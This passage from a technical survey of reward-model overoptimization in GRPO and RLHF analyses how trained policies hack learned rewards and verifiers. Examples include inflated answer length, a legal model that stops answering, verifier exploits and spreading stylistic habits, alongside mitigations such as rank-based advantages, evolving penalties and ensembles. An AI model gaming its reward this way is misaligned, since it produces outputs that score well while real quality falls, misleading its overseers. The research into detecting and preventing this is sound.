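The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the early gain, and $\beta$ sets how fast further training reduces it. The gold score peaks at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where it equals $\beta d^*$. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the gold score peaks at 1.36 when the KL divergence is 7.4 and returns to zero when the divergence reaches about 55. If $\beta$ is 0.4 instead, the peak is 1.79, at a divergence of 20. Cutting $\beta$ by a fifth therefore lets the policy reach almost three times the divergence before the gold score declines, but raises the peak score by only about a third.

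In the experiments, $\alpha$ was nearly the same for all proxy sizes, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew. More preference data also helped, but only above roughly 2,000 comparisons; with fewer, the proxies did little better than chance. Training on four times as much new data improved the proxies, but making four passes over the same data instead of one did not. The 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

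The decline itself says something about the kind of error involved. Suppose the proxy equals the true utility plus independent random noise, as in the model of noisy scores above, and that both follow normal distributions. If an answer scores a certain amount above average, its expected true utility lies above average by that amount times

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(f)}{\operatorname{Var}(f)+\tau^2}.$$

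The factor is 0.91 for prompt A in the earlier example and 0.09 for prompt B. Selecting for high scores is then inefficient, especially on prompt B, but it never makes the answers worse on average. Since the gold score did fall, Gao and colleagues conclude that there was another cause, mainly that answers drifted away from the kind the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the preference data, the proxy may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where people would stop reading.

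The experiment's authors acknowledge that the gold reward is itself a model, so the results do not capture the difference between what annotators pick and what they want.

### What carries over to GRPO

The rise and fall in gold reward probably carries over to GRPO, because it does not depend on PPO. Best-of-$n$ sampling also produces it, though a slightly different formula describes the curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the PPO formula also fits methods that train a policy on preference pairs without a reward model, with half the error of a quadratic fit. That study used GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold reward.

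The coefficients differ between optimizers. At the same KL divergence, best-of-$n$ had both gained and lost far more in real quality than PPO, and Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare different optimizers. A divergence that was safe in a PPO run therefore can't be assumed safe in a GRPO run. The safe divergence also depends on the reward model's training data, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how large a divergence to allow for a given number of comparisons.

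Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty in PPO and found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. The penalty made the policy stop earlier on the same curve of gold score against distance, and at any given distance it raised the proxy score without raising the gold score. They add that the result may be sensitive to hyperparameters. The first section showed that GRPO's penalty does little against a behavior the policy is starting to learn, so there is no particular reason to expect it to do better, though this is an inference.

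Gao and colleagues also predicted, but did not test, the effect of collecting fresh preferences and retraining the reward model $k$ times during training. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score is higher by $\beta d \log k$, and the peak moves out to $k$ times its old distance. Under these assumptions, retraining postpones the decline in gold score, but training too far against any new reward model still lowers it.

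### What GRPO changes

The arguments in this part are derived from the formulas, and none of the experiments described later tests them in isolation. They address how fast the policy moves along the curve and, separately, whether the curve peaks lower.

Length is a convenient example because *Cliff* (2026), a paper on rewarding the correct part of a solution up to its first mistake, has done most of the algebra. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so the paper adds up the advantages over all tokens in a group to get the net pressure towards longer answers. (The sum describes versions of GRPO that weight tokens equally, without the factor $1/T_i$.) Because the advantages sum to zero, the total reduces to

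$$\sum_{i=1}^{G}\hat{A}_i T_i = G\,\rho\,\sigma_T,$$

where $\sigma_T$ is the standard deviation of the lengths and $\rho$ is the correlation between score and length within the group. *Cliff* derives the sign of this pressure for a verifier and concludes that GRPO lengthens answers only when correct answers are longer than incorrect ones, which leaves no length loophole to exploit. With a reward model, the correlation includes whatever the model adds for length itself, so the loophole reopens.

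Suppose that early in training the answers to a prompt differ in quality by a standard deviation of 1 point, and the reward model's bias toward length adds an unrelated variation of 0.1. The correlation between score and length is then about 0.1, and for a group of eight whose lengths vary by 100 tokens, the pressure toward longer answers is about 80. Later, when the policy has learned most of what it can from the prompt, quality varies by only 0.05. The bias is unchanged, but the correlation rises to about 0.89 and the pressure to about 716. Dividing by the spread of scores causes this increase, so with advantages that are only centred, the pressure is 80 at both times.

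Dividing by the standard deviation still leaves the direction of this one group's update unchanged, but it keeps the update at full size when the remaining score differences are mostly error. Without division, the updates would shrink as the scores converged, and the policy would drift more slowly. By this reasoning, division speeds up overoptimization and probably also lowers the peak in real quality, because converged prompts change the shared weights as much as unconverged ones.

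The optimizer weakens the argument about speed. Most trainers use Adam or its variant AdamW, which divide each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size. If the scores on all prompts converged together, Adam would gradually scale the shrinking updates back up. Its usual settings average over about a thousand steps, but the two preference-model runs below with stated lengths lasted only 200 and 400 steps. In runs like those, Adam would restore only part of the updates' original size.

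GRPO's comparison groups create another weakness. If all eight answers in a group share a fault, subtracting the group's mean score cancels the penalty for it, even if the reward model correctly marks the fault down. PPO's value network could still show that all eight answers scored worse than usual, but lowering the probability of all of them would not teach the policy what to write instead. Any method that learns only from its own samples needs at least one sample without the fault. In GRPO, a reward model that slightly favors some habit will first spread it through the groups, and once every answer has it, the groups no longer provide the contrast needed to unlearn it.

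### Length and brevity in recent experiments

In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) measured answer length under standard GRPO, which divides by the group's standard deviation. They trained two Qwen3 models for 400 steps, with groups of eight answers to prompts from real chatbot comparisons. Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, scored the answers, and the reward was the logistic function of the gap between an answer's score and a reference answer's. They evaluated the models on two sets of chat prompts, Arena-Hard without a length correction and AlpacaEval with the length-controlled win rate.

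| | Arena-Hard score | Tokens | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| After GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| After GRPO with rescaled rewards | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| After GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| After GRPO with rescaled rewards | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

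GRPO at least doubled the length of the answers in all four comparisons. With GRPO, the smaller model gained 19 points where the judging did not correct for length and lost 6 where it did. The larger model improved on both, so it learned to do more than pad its answers. All the judges were language models, and training used a KL penalty of 0.001 throughout.

The paper's method rescales the rewards by multiplying each one by $1/(1+a\,T_i/\bar{T})$, where $T_i$ is the answer's length and $\bar{T}$ is the group's mean length. The chat runs used $a = 0.00133$, so an answer of twice the average length lost only about 0.13% of its reward compared with an answer of average length. Yet the larger model's answers on Arena-Hard hardly grew at all. Such a small penalty could have this effect only if many groups' rewards were already extremely close together, so that dividing by the spread magnified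 it. This inference from the coefficient suggests that the late stage described above, with full-size updates and almost no differences in score, does occur in practice.

Answers also grow longer under other methods. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared several methods that train in rounds against a learned preference model. By the third round, their answers had reached 2,400 to 3,300 tokens, while length-controlled win rates stalled. The paper's own method held length at about 1,600 tokens. Its preference model scores answers along several dimensions, and the method normalizes each one separately, which kept any dimension that correlates with length from dominating the total.

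Whether completions grow or shrink depends on the reward. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) used GRPO to train against sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, with a reward made of separate components. The first version gained reward briefly, then collapsed into very short completions as its KL divergence rose, a failure that checking only for padding would miss. Imposing a minimum length stabilized training.

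### A legal model that stopped answering

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, tested an extreme case, a reward based only on surface features. They used GRPO with division and groups of eight to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on yes-or-no questions from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks. The reward was a weighted sum of the number of citations, the number of legal terms and the length, each measured against the untrained model's average. This reward is a hand-written formula, not a learned reward model. It has no random noise and gives no credit for correct answers, so it isolates systematic error.

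Accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50.0% to 7.2% during training, mostly because the model stopped giving answers. The share of responses with a properly formatted answer line fell from 90.0% to 10.9%, which accounts for the whole drop. The answers the trained model did give were right 65.7% of the time, compared with 55.6% before training, but the later figure is based on about 35 answers, and on a smaller test set the same measure fell to one in five. The reward increased with length up to about 308 words, while the training setup cut every response off after 256 tokens. By the end of training, responses filled all 256 tokens, leaving no room for an answer line at the end.

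Sahoo and Shenk prove that under a reward that ignores the answer, a policy that never commits to an answer scores at least as well as one that does, provided that style does not depend on whether an answer appears. The proof adds little to the experiment, because the reward was built to ignore the answer. Sahoo and Shenk say they cannot tell whether the model learned not to answer or the length limit cut its answers off, and that testing the trained model with a higher limit would settle it. A learned reward model would be a less extreme case, because annotators tend to mark down responses that never answer the question. Quality did not rise early in training, presumably because nothing in the reward tracked it. The model started at chance level, and the KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.02, did not prevent the collapse.

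A flawed verifier can also cause scores to rise while real quality falls. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), GRPO runs that sampled only 320 responses each raised the verifier's acceptance rate from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five repetitions showed the same pattern. More than half of the starting model's answers already exploited the flaw, so GRPO only had to make an existing behavior more common.

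### Counselling, fiction and evolving penalties

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed record of overoptimization with preference reward models under a GRPO-style method. They trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on two tasks whose answers no program can check. In the first, the policy writes a counsellor's next reply to a patient, and a reward model trained on clinical psychologists' preferences scores the reply. In the second, the policy writes a short story, and a reward model trained on readers' preferences between stories scores it. Each group had 16 answers, and the runs lasted 200 steps. They centred the advantages without scaling them and took the rest of the loss from newer variants of GRPO.

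Two outside benchmarks, both with language models as judges, measured real quality. MindEval simulates whole conversations with 50 patients and rates them from 1 to 6, and EQ-Bench Creative Writing rates 96 stories from 0 to 100.

| | Best checkpoint | Average over steps 150–200 | Step 200 | Reward model's score, steps 150–200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
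| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Stories, reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Stories, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

With the reward model alone, the benchmark scores rose, peaked and declined while the reward model's score kept climbing, as in Gao and colleagues' curves. This happened without division by the spread, so division is not necessary for reward hacking, although *Pref-GRPO* attributes reward hacking in image models to it. Division may still worsen the problem, but this experiment did not vary it.

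The exploits were mostly small habits that became very common. In counselling, the share of replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. In fiction, almost every story contained the word "galactic" by the end of training, whatever the prompt. The habits also spread to the model's private reasoning, which the reward model never scored. The share of reasoning traces that named the online forum the writing prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%.

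A reward that scores one reply at a time cannot detect some of these faults. For example, opening with "Okay" is a flaw only when most replies do it. On MindEval, about half of the decline from the peak came from one of the five criteria, which covers naturalness and templated phrasing. Its score fell from 3.29 to 2.52, while clinical accuracy fell only from 3.66 to 3.54.

The remedy that Baldo and colleagues propose is to look for such habits during training and charge for them. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent answers, together with their scores and whether their advantages were positive or negative. It then looks for bad habits in the answers that training is reinforcing and describes each one as a rule that a judge can check on a single answer. A rule needs evidence from at least two groups, a second check discards rules that duplicate existing ones, and at most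 one new rule enters the list at a time. A smaller model then checks every training answer against the whole list. The reward becomes

$$r_t(x,y) = r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - \lambda \sum_{j} h_j(x,y),$$

where $h_j$ is 1 if the answer breaks rule $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. A rule leaves the list when no sampled answer breaks it any longer. All this runs alongside training without interrupting it.

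The counselling run collected 20 rules, starting at step 5. They include rules against asking several questions at once, offering the patient a menu of options and giving an unrequested explanation of the neuroscience behind a breathing exercise. The fiction run collected 15, including rules against inflated length, plots that escalate to a cosmic scale and sceptical characters who suddenly change their minds. Without penalties, over 90% of the counselling replies at the end of training broke at least one of the 20 rules, and the average reply broke more than four, compared with fewer than two with penalties. Common habits never disappeared completely, so their rules stayed on the list, which tended to grow.

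Such penalties work better before a habit becomes widespread, because a penalty that every answer in a group incurs cancels out. When 60% of answers show the habit, a group of 16 almost always contains one that doesn't. At 99%, about 85% of groups contain no such answer, and the penalty has no effect in those groups. Frequent checks are therefore worthwhile, since a habit is far easier to remove while it is still spreading.

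In the last quarter of the counselling run, the model trained with penalties scored 0.45 points higher than the one trained without them. Stopping the run without penalties at its best checkpoint would have kept 0.30 of those points, so the advantage over perfectly timed early stopping was 0.15 points. For fiction, that advantage was 1.9 of 4.8 points. The penalties also reflect a strong language model's opinion of good writing, which may resemble the benchmark judge's opinion. In the main results, the same model, GLM 5.2, both proposed the rules and judged the benchmark. Baldo and colleagues had two other models rate the same counselling conversations and found final gaps of 0.46 and 0.64 points respectively, so the result does not depend on one judge. However, it comes from a single pair of counselling runs, and no patients or clinicians rated the final models.

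They also tried two more conventional fixes. One was to train on whole conversations with a simulated patient, each with up to four replies, so that the reward model's input would include the policy's repetition. MindEval scores still rose and then fell when the reward model was the only source of reward, and the policy developed some of the same habits.

The other was to retrain the counselling reward model on the discovered exploits. Baldo and colleagues added about 15,000 pairs to the original 30,000, each pairing a high-scoring answer that broke no rule with an answer to the same prompt that broke at least one. Test accuracy barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%. A policy trained against the new reward model went through the same rise and fall, but with mostly different exploits. This fits a weaker finding by Gao and colleagues, that reward models with equal validation loss seem about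 equally robust to optimization. The experiment doesn't fully test repeated human feedback, because the new pairs came from a language model's rules and the reward model was retrained only once.

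## Using ranks and pairwise comparisons in place of raw scores

One way to handle unreliable score gaps is to discard them and keep only the order of the answers. If annotators always prefer one kind of answer to another, the Bradley-Terry loss used to train the reward model keeps falling as the gap between the two scores widens, so no finite gap is correct. The learned gap then depends on incidental factors, such as training time, but the order is still right. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026) argue in *GOPO* that, for this reason, comparisons between answers are often more reliable than score differences, and that GRPO wrongly relies on the differences.

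*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested how well gaps between reward scores predict the strength of a preference. It trained reward models on HelpSteer2, a set of human ratings, with three comparison-based methods, then froze each model and fitted thresholds that translate its score gaps into grades of preference strength. On 448 test pairs, the best of the three predicted the exact grade 16.1% of the time. A model that learned its scores and thresholds together, the approach the paper was promoting, was right 29.7% of the time, so preference strength is hard to predict even for a model built to do it.

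Gaps between raw scores carry some information. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao et al., 2025) found that Bradley-Terry probabilities computed from score gaps matched measured win rates well until reward hacking set in. This result is for averages over many prompts, so individual gaps could still be far off.

### Group preference reward shaping

Zhu and colleagues proposed the simplest rank-based version of GRPO, called group preference reward shaping (GPRS). The reward model scores the group as usual, and each answer's reward is then the share of the group that it matches or beats:

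$$B_i = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} \mathbf{1}\big(r_i \ge r_j\big), \qquad \hat{A}_i = B_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} B_j.$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Every answer matches itself, so in a group of four without ties the shares are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. GPRS subtracts their mean but does not divide by their standard deviation. The first design compared each answer with answers from the previous version of the policy, but storing that version and its samples takes extra memory, so Zhu and colleagues compared answers within the group instead.

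As the group grows, an answer's share approaches its percentile among all the answers the policy might give. *InfAlign* (2024) trains on a similar percentile, measured among a reference model's answers, and shows that its distribution does not depend on the reward model. Zhu and colleagues prove that, with an unlimited group and no penalty for diverging from the reference model, an ideal update gives a policy that beats its predecessor at least half the time. The proof uses the reward model to determine which answer wins, so the guarantee would still hold even if real quality fell. The average share is 0.625 in every group of four without ties, however good the answers are, so a trainer has to log the raw scores to see progress.

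The experiments used TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts to summarize, and Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations that people compared for helpfulness and harmlessness. Supervised fine-tuning used 20% of each dataset, the reward model used 40%, and reinforcement learning used the rest, with four answers per prompt. GPT-4o-mini compared each trained model's answers with those of the supervised model. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each trained model won. REINFORCE++ is a related method that normalizes across the whole batch.

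| | TL;DR, Llama3-8B | TL;DR, Pythia-2.8B | HH, Llama3-8B | HH, Pythia-2.8B | HH average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE++ | 51.06 | 65.56 | 65.35 | 55.54 | 60.44 |
| GRPO | 52.50 | 57.58 | 55.14 | 56.03 | 55.59 |
| GPRS | 59.57 | 66.47 | 65.73 | 64.27 | 65.00 |

GPRS beat GRPO by 7 to 11 points in every column. REINFORCE++, which uses the raw gaps, came within a point of GPRS in two columns and trailed it by more than 8 in the other two. A variant of GPRS with an extra weighting term scored about 1 point lower than plain GPRS on HH with Llama3-8B and 2 points higher with Pythia-2.8B, which shows roughly how much two nearly identical methods can differ.

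Zhu and colleagues also plotted the raw score and answer length for Llama3-8B on HH. Training with GRPO and REINFORCE++ raised the score considerably, largely because the models wrote very long answers, many of them repetitive or uninformative. GPRS also raised the score, but without this growth in length. In one example, a user asks when to visit Hawaii, and the GRPO model describes how a shop's card reader authorizes payments.

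On both datasets, REINFORCE++ was as sensitive to reward model size as GRPO, while the win rates of GPRS stayed high and fairly level from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Ranks can't fully explain this difference, because GRPO already removes the offset and scale of a reward model's scores, and a small reward model that puts answers in the wrong order misleads GPRS as much as GRPO.

### What ranks change in the advantages

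Under GPRS, a group of four answers with no ties always receives the advantages −0.375, −0.125, 0.125 and 0.375. This helps with outliers, which under standard GRPO shrink the differences among the other answers' advantages. A strange answer with an extremely high score gets the same advantage as any other top-ranked answer, and the other three keep their usual spacing.

Ranks enlarge small gaps just as division by the standard deviation does. The group that scored 2.01 to 2.04 gets exactly the same advantages as the group that scored 1 to 4. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their rank-based method amplifies small differences, but they call those differences reliable. That reliability depends on the prompt. In the earlier example with two prompts of equal noise, suppose that quality and noise both follow normal distributions. The reward model then orders 90% of answer pairs correctly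 for prompt A, where answers clearly differ in quality, but only 60% for prompt B, where they hardly differ. Ranks still give both prompts equal weight, although the order is least reliable where the gaps are smallest.

Ranks also preserve much of the pattern of advantages within a group. In an untied group of four, the correlation between standard and rank-based advantages is always at least 0.77. It is lowest when three scores are nearly equal and the fourth is far from them.

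The larger difference between GPRS and GRPO in the experiments may be the scale of their advantages, which have a standard deviation of 0.28 under GPRS and 1 under GRPO. Zhu and colleagues gave every method the same KL coefficient, 0.05, so the penalty was about 3.6 times as strong relative to the reward under GPRS. A GRPO run with a coefficient of about 0.18 would show how much of the gain came from the stronger penalty. Without such a run, the short answers could mean that GPRS exploits the reward model less, or only that its policy moved less from its starting point.

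GOPO, the method of Choi and colleagues, uses the same ranks on a larger scale. The best answer gets an advantage of +2, the worst −2, and the others are evenly spaced between them:

$$\hat{A}_i = 2 - (\operatorname{rank}_i - 1)\,\frac{4}{G-1}.$$

For a group of eight, these advantages are about 4.6 times those of GPRS. Their mean square is

$$\frac{4(G+1)}{3(G-1)},$$

or 1.71 for a group of eight, against 1 for GRPO. Choi and colleagues show that the random part of the gradient grows by the same factor, and they expect GOPO to move away from its starting point faster as a result.

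The GOPO experiments used a Skywork reward model to train three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, on summarization and general chat. GOPO reached a higher reward than GRPO throughout training, which alone is weak evidence of better answers, but a language-model judge also preferred its answers at most matched steps. GOPO matched GRPO's final validation reward early, at step 100 for the largest model, and then won 52% of comparisons with the finished GRPO model. It therefore reached roughly equal quality in less time, though some of the speed may come from its larger advantages. However, GPRS also did better than GRPO, with smaller advantages than GRPO's, which is some reason to credit the ranks themselves.

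### Soft win rates

A ranking treats a gap of 0.01 as a full win. A soft win rate replaces each win or loss with the probability of winning under the Bradley-Terry model:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}.$$

When two answers have nearly equal scores, each gets close to 0.5 from the comparison. For small gaps the logistic function is almost a straight line with slope 1/4, so the centred soft win rate is about a quarter of the centred score (times $G/(G-1)$). For large gaps it levels off, so an outlier's centred win rate is at most 0.5. The table shows the advantages that four rules give to three groups, in order of score.

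| Rule | Scores 1, 2, 3, 4 | Scores 2.01, 2.02, 2.03, 2.04 | Scores 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | −0.59, −0.58, −0.57, 1.73 |
| Centred scores | −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 | −0.015, −0.005, 0.005, 0.015 | −7.3, −7.2, −7.1, 21.7 |
| Ranks (GPRS) | −0.375, −0.125, 0.125, 0.375 | −0.375, −0.125, 0.125, 0.375 | −0.375, −0.125, 0.125, 0.375 |
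| Soft win rates, centred | −0.355, −0.127, 0.127, 0.355 | −0.005, −0.002, 0.002, 0.005 | −0.19, −0.17, −0.14, 0.50 |

The soft version is the only one of the four that both limits the outlier and leaves the tight group with almost no influence. Dividing by the group's standard deviation restores the tight group's influence, bringing its values back to about ±1.34 and ±0.45. The soft version also relies on the size of the score gaps, which ranks are used to avoid. If a reward model's scores are ten times too spread out, its soft win rates behave almost like ranks. If they are ten times too compressed, the prompts have almost no effect.

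Fu and colleagues tested a related method called Preference as Reward, which compares each answer with a reference answer instead of the rest of the group. The reward is the logistic function of the difference between the two answers' scores. It rises fastest when the policy is about as good as the reference model and flattens out as the policy becomes better than the reference, where they find that reward hacking is more likely. They trained a two-billion-parameter Gemma model with PPO and had DeepSeek-V3 compare its answers with those of the supervised starting model. After one epoch, PPO on the raw score won 0.1% of length-controlled comparisons, while PPO with Preference as Reward won 70.8%.

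The effect was smaller under GRPO. Fu and colleagues take this as support for their view that much of the benefit comes from stabilizing PPO's value network, which has trouble fitting very large rewards. GRPO has no value network. The effect may also be smaller because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. Suppose four answers beat the reference by 5, 5.5, 6 and 6.5 points. Their rewards lie between 0.993 and 0.999, so little incentive to improve further remains, as intended. But subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns these rewards into advantages from −1.53 to +1.11, which restores much of the incentive. The experiments on answer length by Li, Lou and colleagues used this kind of reward with standard GRPO, and the answers still at least doubled in length.

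### Models that compare pairs directly

Errors in scores can carry over to ranks computed from them. A pairwise reward model instead compares two answers directly and picks the better one. *Pref-GRPO* uses such a model to train FLUX.1-dev, a text-to-image model, so its results may not apply to text generation. In each group of eight images, every image's reward is the share of its seven comparisons that it wins. GRPO then normalizes these win rates as usual, including dividing by their standard deviation.

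The paper points out that win rates spread out between 0 and 1, unlike the compressed scores that cause what it calls "illusory advantage", so the standard deviation used as the divisor is no longer tiny. The same is true of any ranking. If the comparisons are consistent, eight images have win rates of 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.33, whether the images differ greatly or hardly at all. The larger spread therefore doesn't show that the reward model has found larger differences.

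Direct pairwise comparisons can contradict one another, which gives them information that ranks computed from scores lack. If a model judged eight nearly identical images by tossing a coin for each pair, their win rates would typically have a standard deviation of about 0.19. When the advantages are centred but not rescaled, the squared advantages in such a group would sum to about a third of those in a consistently ranked group, so noisy prompts would get less weight. Dividing the advantages by their standard deviation removes this benefit.

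The reported gains are substantial. They were measured on UniGenBench, which the same team built to test how well images follow their prompts, and GenEval, an older outside test.

| | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 61.30 | 62.92 |
| GRPO on UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 |
| GRPO on win rates computed from the same scores | 64.32 | 68.13 |
| GRPO on win rates from the pairwise model | 69.46 | 70.53 |

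Replacing scores with ranks, isolated in the third row, accounts for 0.7 of the 5.8 points gained on UniGenBench and 0.9 of the 3.3 on GenEval. Most of the measured improvement therefore came from the different reward model. The paper nevertheless calls relative comparison the key stabilizing factor, because training on raw UnifiedReward scores made the images drift towards an unnaturally dark style and converting the same scores to win rates substantially reduced the drift.

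In the paper's robustness test, randomly flipping 10% of the pairwise verdicts during training lowered the UniGenBench score only from 69.46 to 67.92. Random errors like these average out across prompts. A comparison model that consistently favors dark images would be a harder test and closer to the failures the paper describes.

Comparing answers directly takes more computation than scoring them separately, because a group of $G$ answers contains $G(G-1)/2$ pairs. That is 28 pairs for a group of eight, 120 for sixteen and 2,016 for the 64 answers per prompt that the DeepSeek team used. In a group of eight, the reward model reads each answer seven times instead of once. *Pref-GRPO* found that using win rates instead of ordinary scores increased the time spent on rewards in each training step from 3 to 7 seconds with groups of eight, and from 5 to 22 seconds with groups of sixteen. The time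 grew more slowly than the number of requests because the server handled many requests in parallel. Language models that judge long documents would probably take longer.

*Tournament-GRPO* (2026), which deals with long-form writing, includes a baseline that compares every pair of answers in a group and uses each answer's win rate as its GRPO reward. Comparing only some pairs takes less compute. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) splits each group into random disjoint pairs and judges each pair twice, once in each order, to counter a judge's bias towards one position. Eight answers then need eight judgments, but each answer meets only one opponent, so a mediocre answer can win by being paired with a weak one. Ranking answers by an ordinary reward model's scores adds almost no compute, since it only requires sorting.

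### Preferences with several dimensions

*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* keeps the pairwise form without paying for a reward-model call on every pair. Its reward model reads each answer once and describes it with $2k$ numbers, which make up $k$ pairs of coordinates. Each pair of coordinates places the answer at a point in a plane, and the score of answer $y_i$ against $y_j$ in plane $l$ is

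$$s_l(y_i, y_j) = v_i^{(2l)}v_j^{(2l-1)} - v_i^{(2l-1)}v_j^{(2l)}.$$

The model represents each answer as a point in each of several planes and scores a pair of answers in each plane. Swapping the answers flips the sign of the score. If the two points lie on a circle around the origin, the score is proportional to the sine of the angle between them. Three answers spaced 120 degrees apart therefore each beat the next in a cycle, which Bradley-Terry scores can't represent. The total preference is a weighted sum of the scores over the planes, and a logistic function turns it into a probability.

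In each plane, the trainer averages each answer's scores against the rest of its group, then normalizes the averages by subtracting the group mean and dividing by the standard deviation. It adds the normalized averages across planes to get one advantage per answer. The paper describes weights that depend on the prompt, but its table of settings shows that the main runs weighted every plane equally. With three equally weighted planes, an answer that is 1 standard deviation above average in one plane and 0.6 below in the other two has an advantage of −0.2, so a gain in one plane doesn't produce a positive advantage if the answer loses enough in the others.

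Normalizing each plane separately gives a plane in which the eight answers barely differ as much influence as one in which they differ widely. The paper acknowledges that the normalization amplifies any bias in the reward model, and it attributes the slight decline in its results with more than three planes to amplified noise.

The main experiment trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with groups of eight and an 8-billion-parameter reward model. After three epochs, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4-turbo as judge, was 56.51%, compared with 41.92% for GRPO with a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on the same data. The GRPO baseline had peaked before the third epoch, so the gap between the best checkpoints was smaller than 14.6 points. With a single plane the method scored 44.21%, so most of its advantage came from adding planes. Normalizing all planes with one mean and standard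 deviation, instead of separately, lowered the score to 52.34% and lengthened the answers from 1,600 to 2,104 tokens.

The paper adds a drift controller, which monitors how the variation among answers is divided between the planes. If $\alpha_l^{(t)}$ is the share of plane $l$ at step $t$, the drift is the KL divergence of the current shares from those at the start:

$$\mathcal{D}(t) = \sum_{l=1}^{k}\alpha_l^{(t)}\log\frac{\alpha_l^{(t)}}{\alpha_l^{(0)}}.$$

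When the drift exceeds 0.2, the controller lowers the weight of planes whose share has grown, raises that of the others, and multiplies the KL coefficient by 1.5, up to a ceiling. Once the drift falls back under 0.2, the settings gradually return to normal. The idea is that a policy exploiting one flaw will concentrate its variation in one plane, which a trainer can detect without an outside measure of quality.

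| Length-controlled win rate after epoch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-billion reward model, no controller | 49.74 | 55.92 | 52.84 | 51.46 | 47.82 |
| 8-billion reward model, controller | 49.83 | 53.96 | 56.51 | 56.84 | 56.47 |
| 2-billion reward model, no controller | 45.39 | 48.62 | 47.13 | 43.85 | 39.27 |
| 2-billion reward model, controller | 45.62 | 48.93 | 51.08 | 50.81 | 50.18 |

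With the controller, quality levels off near its peak, whereas without it quality rises and then falls as in Gao and colleagues' experiments, even though the reward has several dimensions. Stopping the uncontrolled runs at their best epoch would have given 55.92% and 48.62%, so the controller raised the best score by only 0.9 and 2.5 points. Its main benefit is that the trainer does not need to know when to stop.

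The reported drift doesn't fully explain these gains. In the uncontrolled run with the larger reward model, drift was only 0.11 at the end of the third epoch, well under the 0.2 that triggers the controller, yet the controlled run scored 3.7 points higher. The drift may have exceeded 0.2 for a while in the middle of the run, or the two runs may have differed by chance. The uncontrolled run was 2 points ahead after the second epoch, which suggests that chance differences of that size are possible. Setting the threshold at 0.05 lowered the score to 52.44%, about the same as with no controller, because a policy that is learning properly also shifts its variation between planes.

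## Weighting responses by how reliable their scores are

Ranks and win rates apply one rule to every answer in every group. Another approach keeps the scores but gives less weight to answers whose scores are probably wrong. The trainer then needs an estimate of the error in each score, which it can't get from the scores of a single group, as the example of prompts A and B showed.

### Several reward models instead of one

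An ensemble, a set of reward models that all score the same answer, can provide such an estimate. Suppose three reward models score a plain answer 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 and a flashy one 1.0, 2.5 and 4.0. The flashy answer has the higher average, 2.5 against 2.0, but its scores vary more. Worst-case optimization uses the lowest score, which ranks the plain answer higher, 1.9 to 1.0. Uncertainty-weighted optimization (UWO) subtracts a penalty for this variation from the average. If the penalty is one standard deviation, the plain answer scores 1.92 and the flashy one 1.28.

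Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive these rules from a single expression. For an ensemble of $J$ models it reads

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log\Big(\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} e^{-r_j/\beta}\Big).$$

A very large $\beta$ gives the average of the scores, and a $\beta$ near zero gives the lowest of them. Keeping only the first two terms of the expression's expansion gives the average minus the variance divided by $2\beta$, which is a form of UWO. At $\beta = 1$, the plain answer gets 2.00 and the flashy one gets 1.86.

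Extra models help less when their errors are alike. If every model's error has variance $v$ and the average correlation between two models' errors is $\gamma$, the error of the ensemble's average has variance

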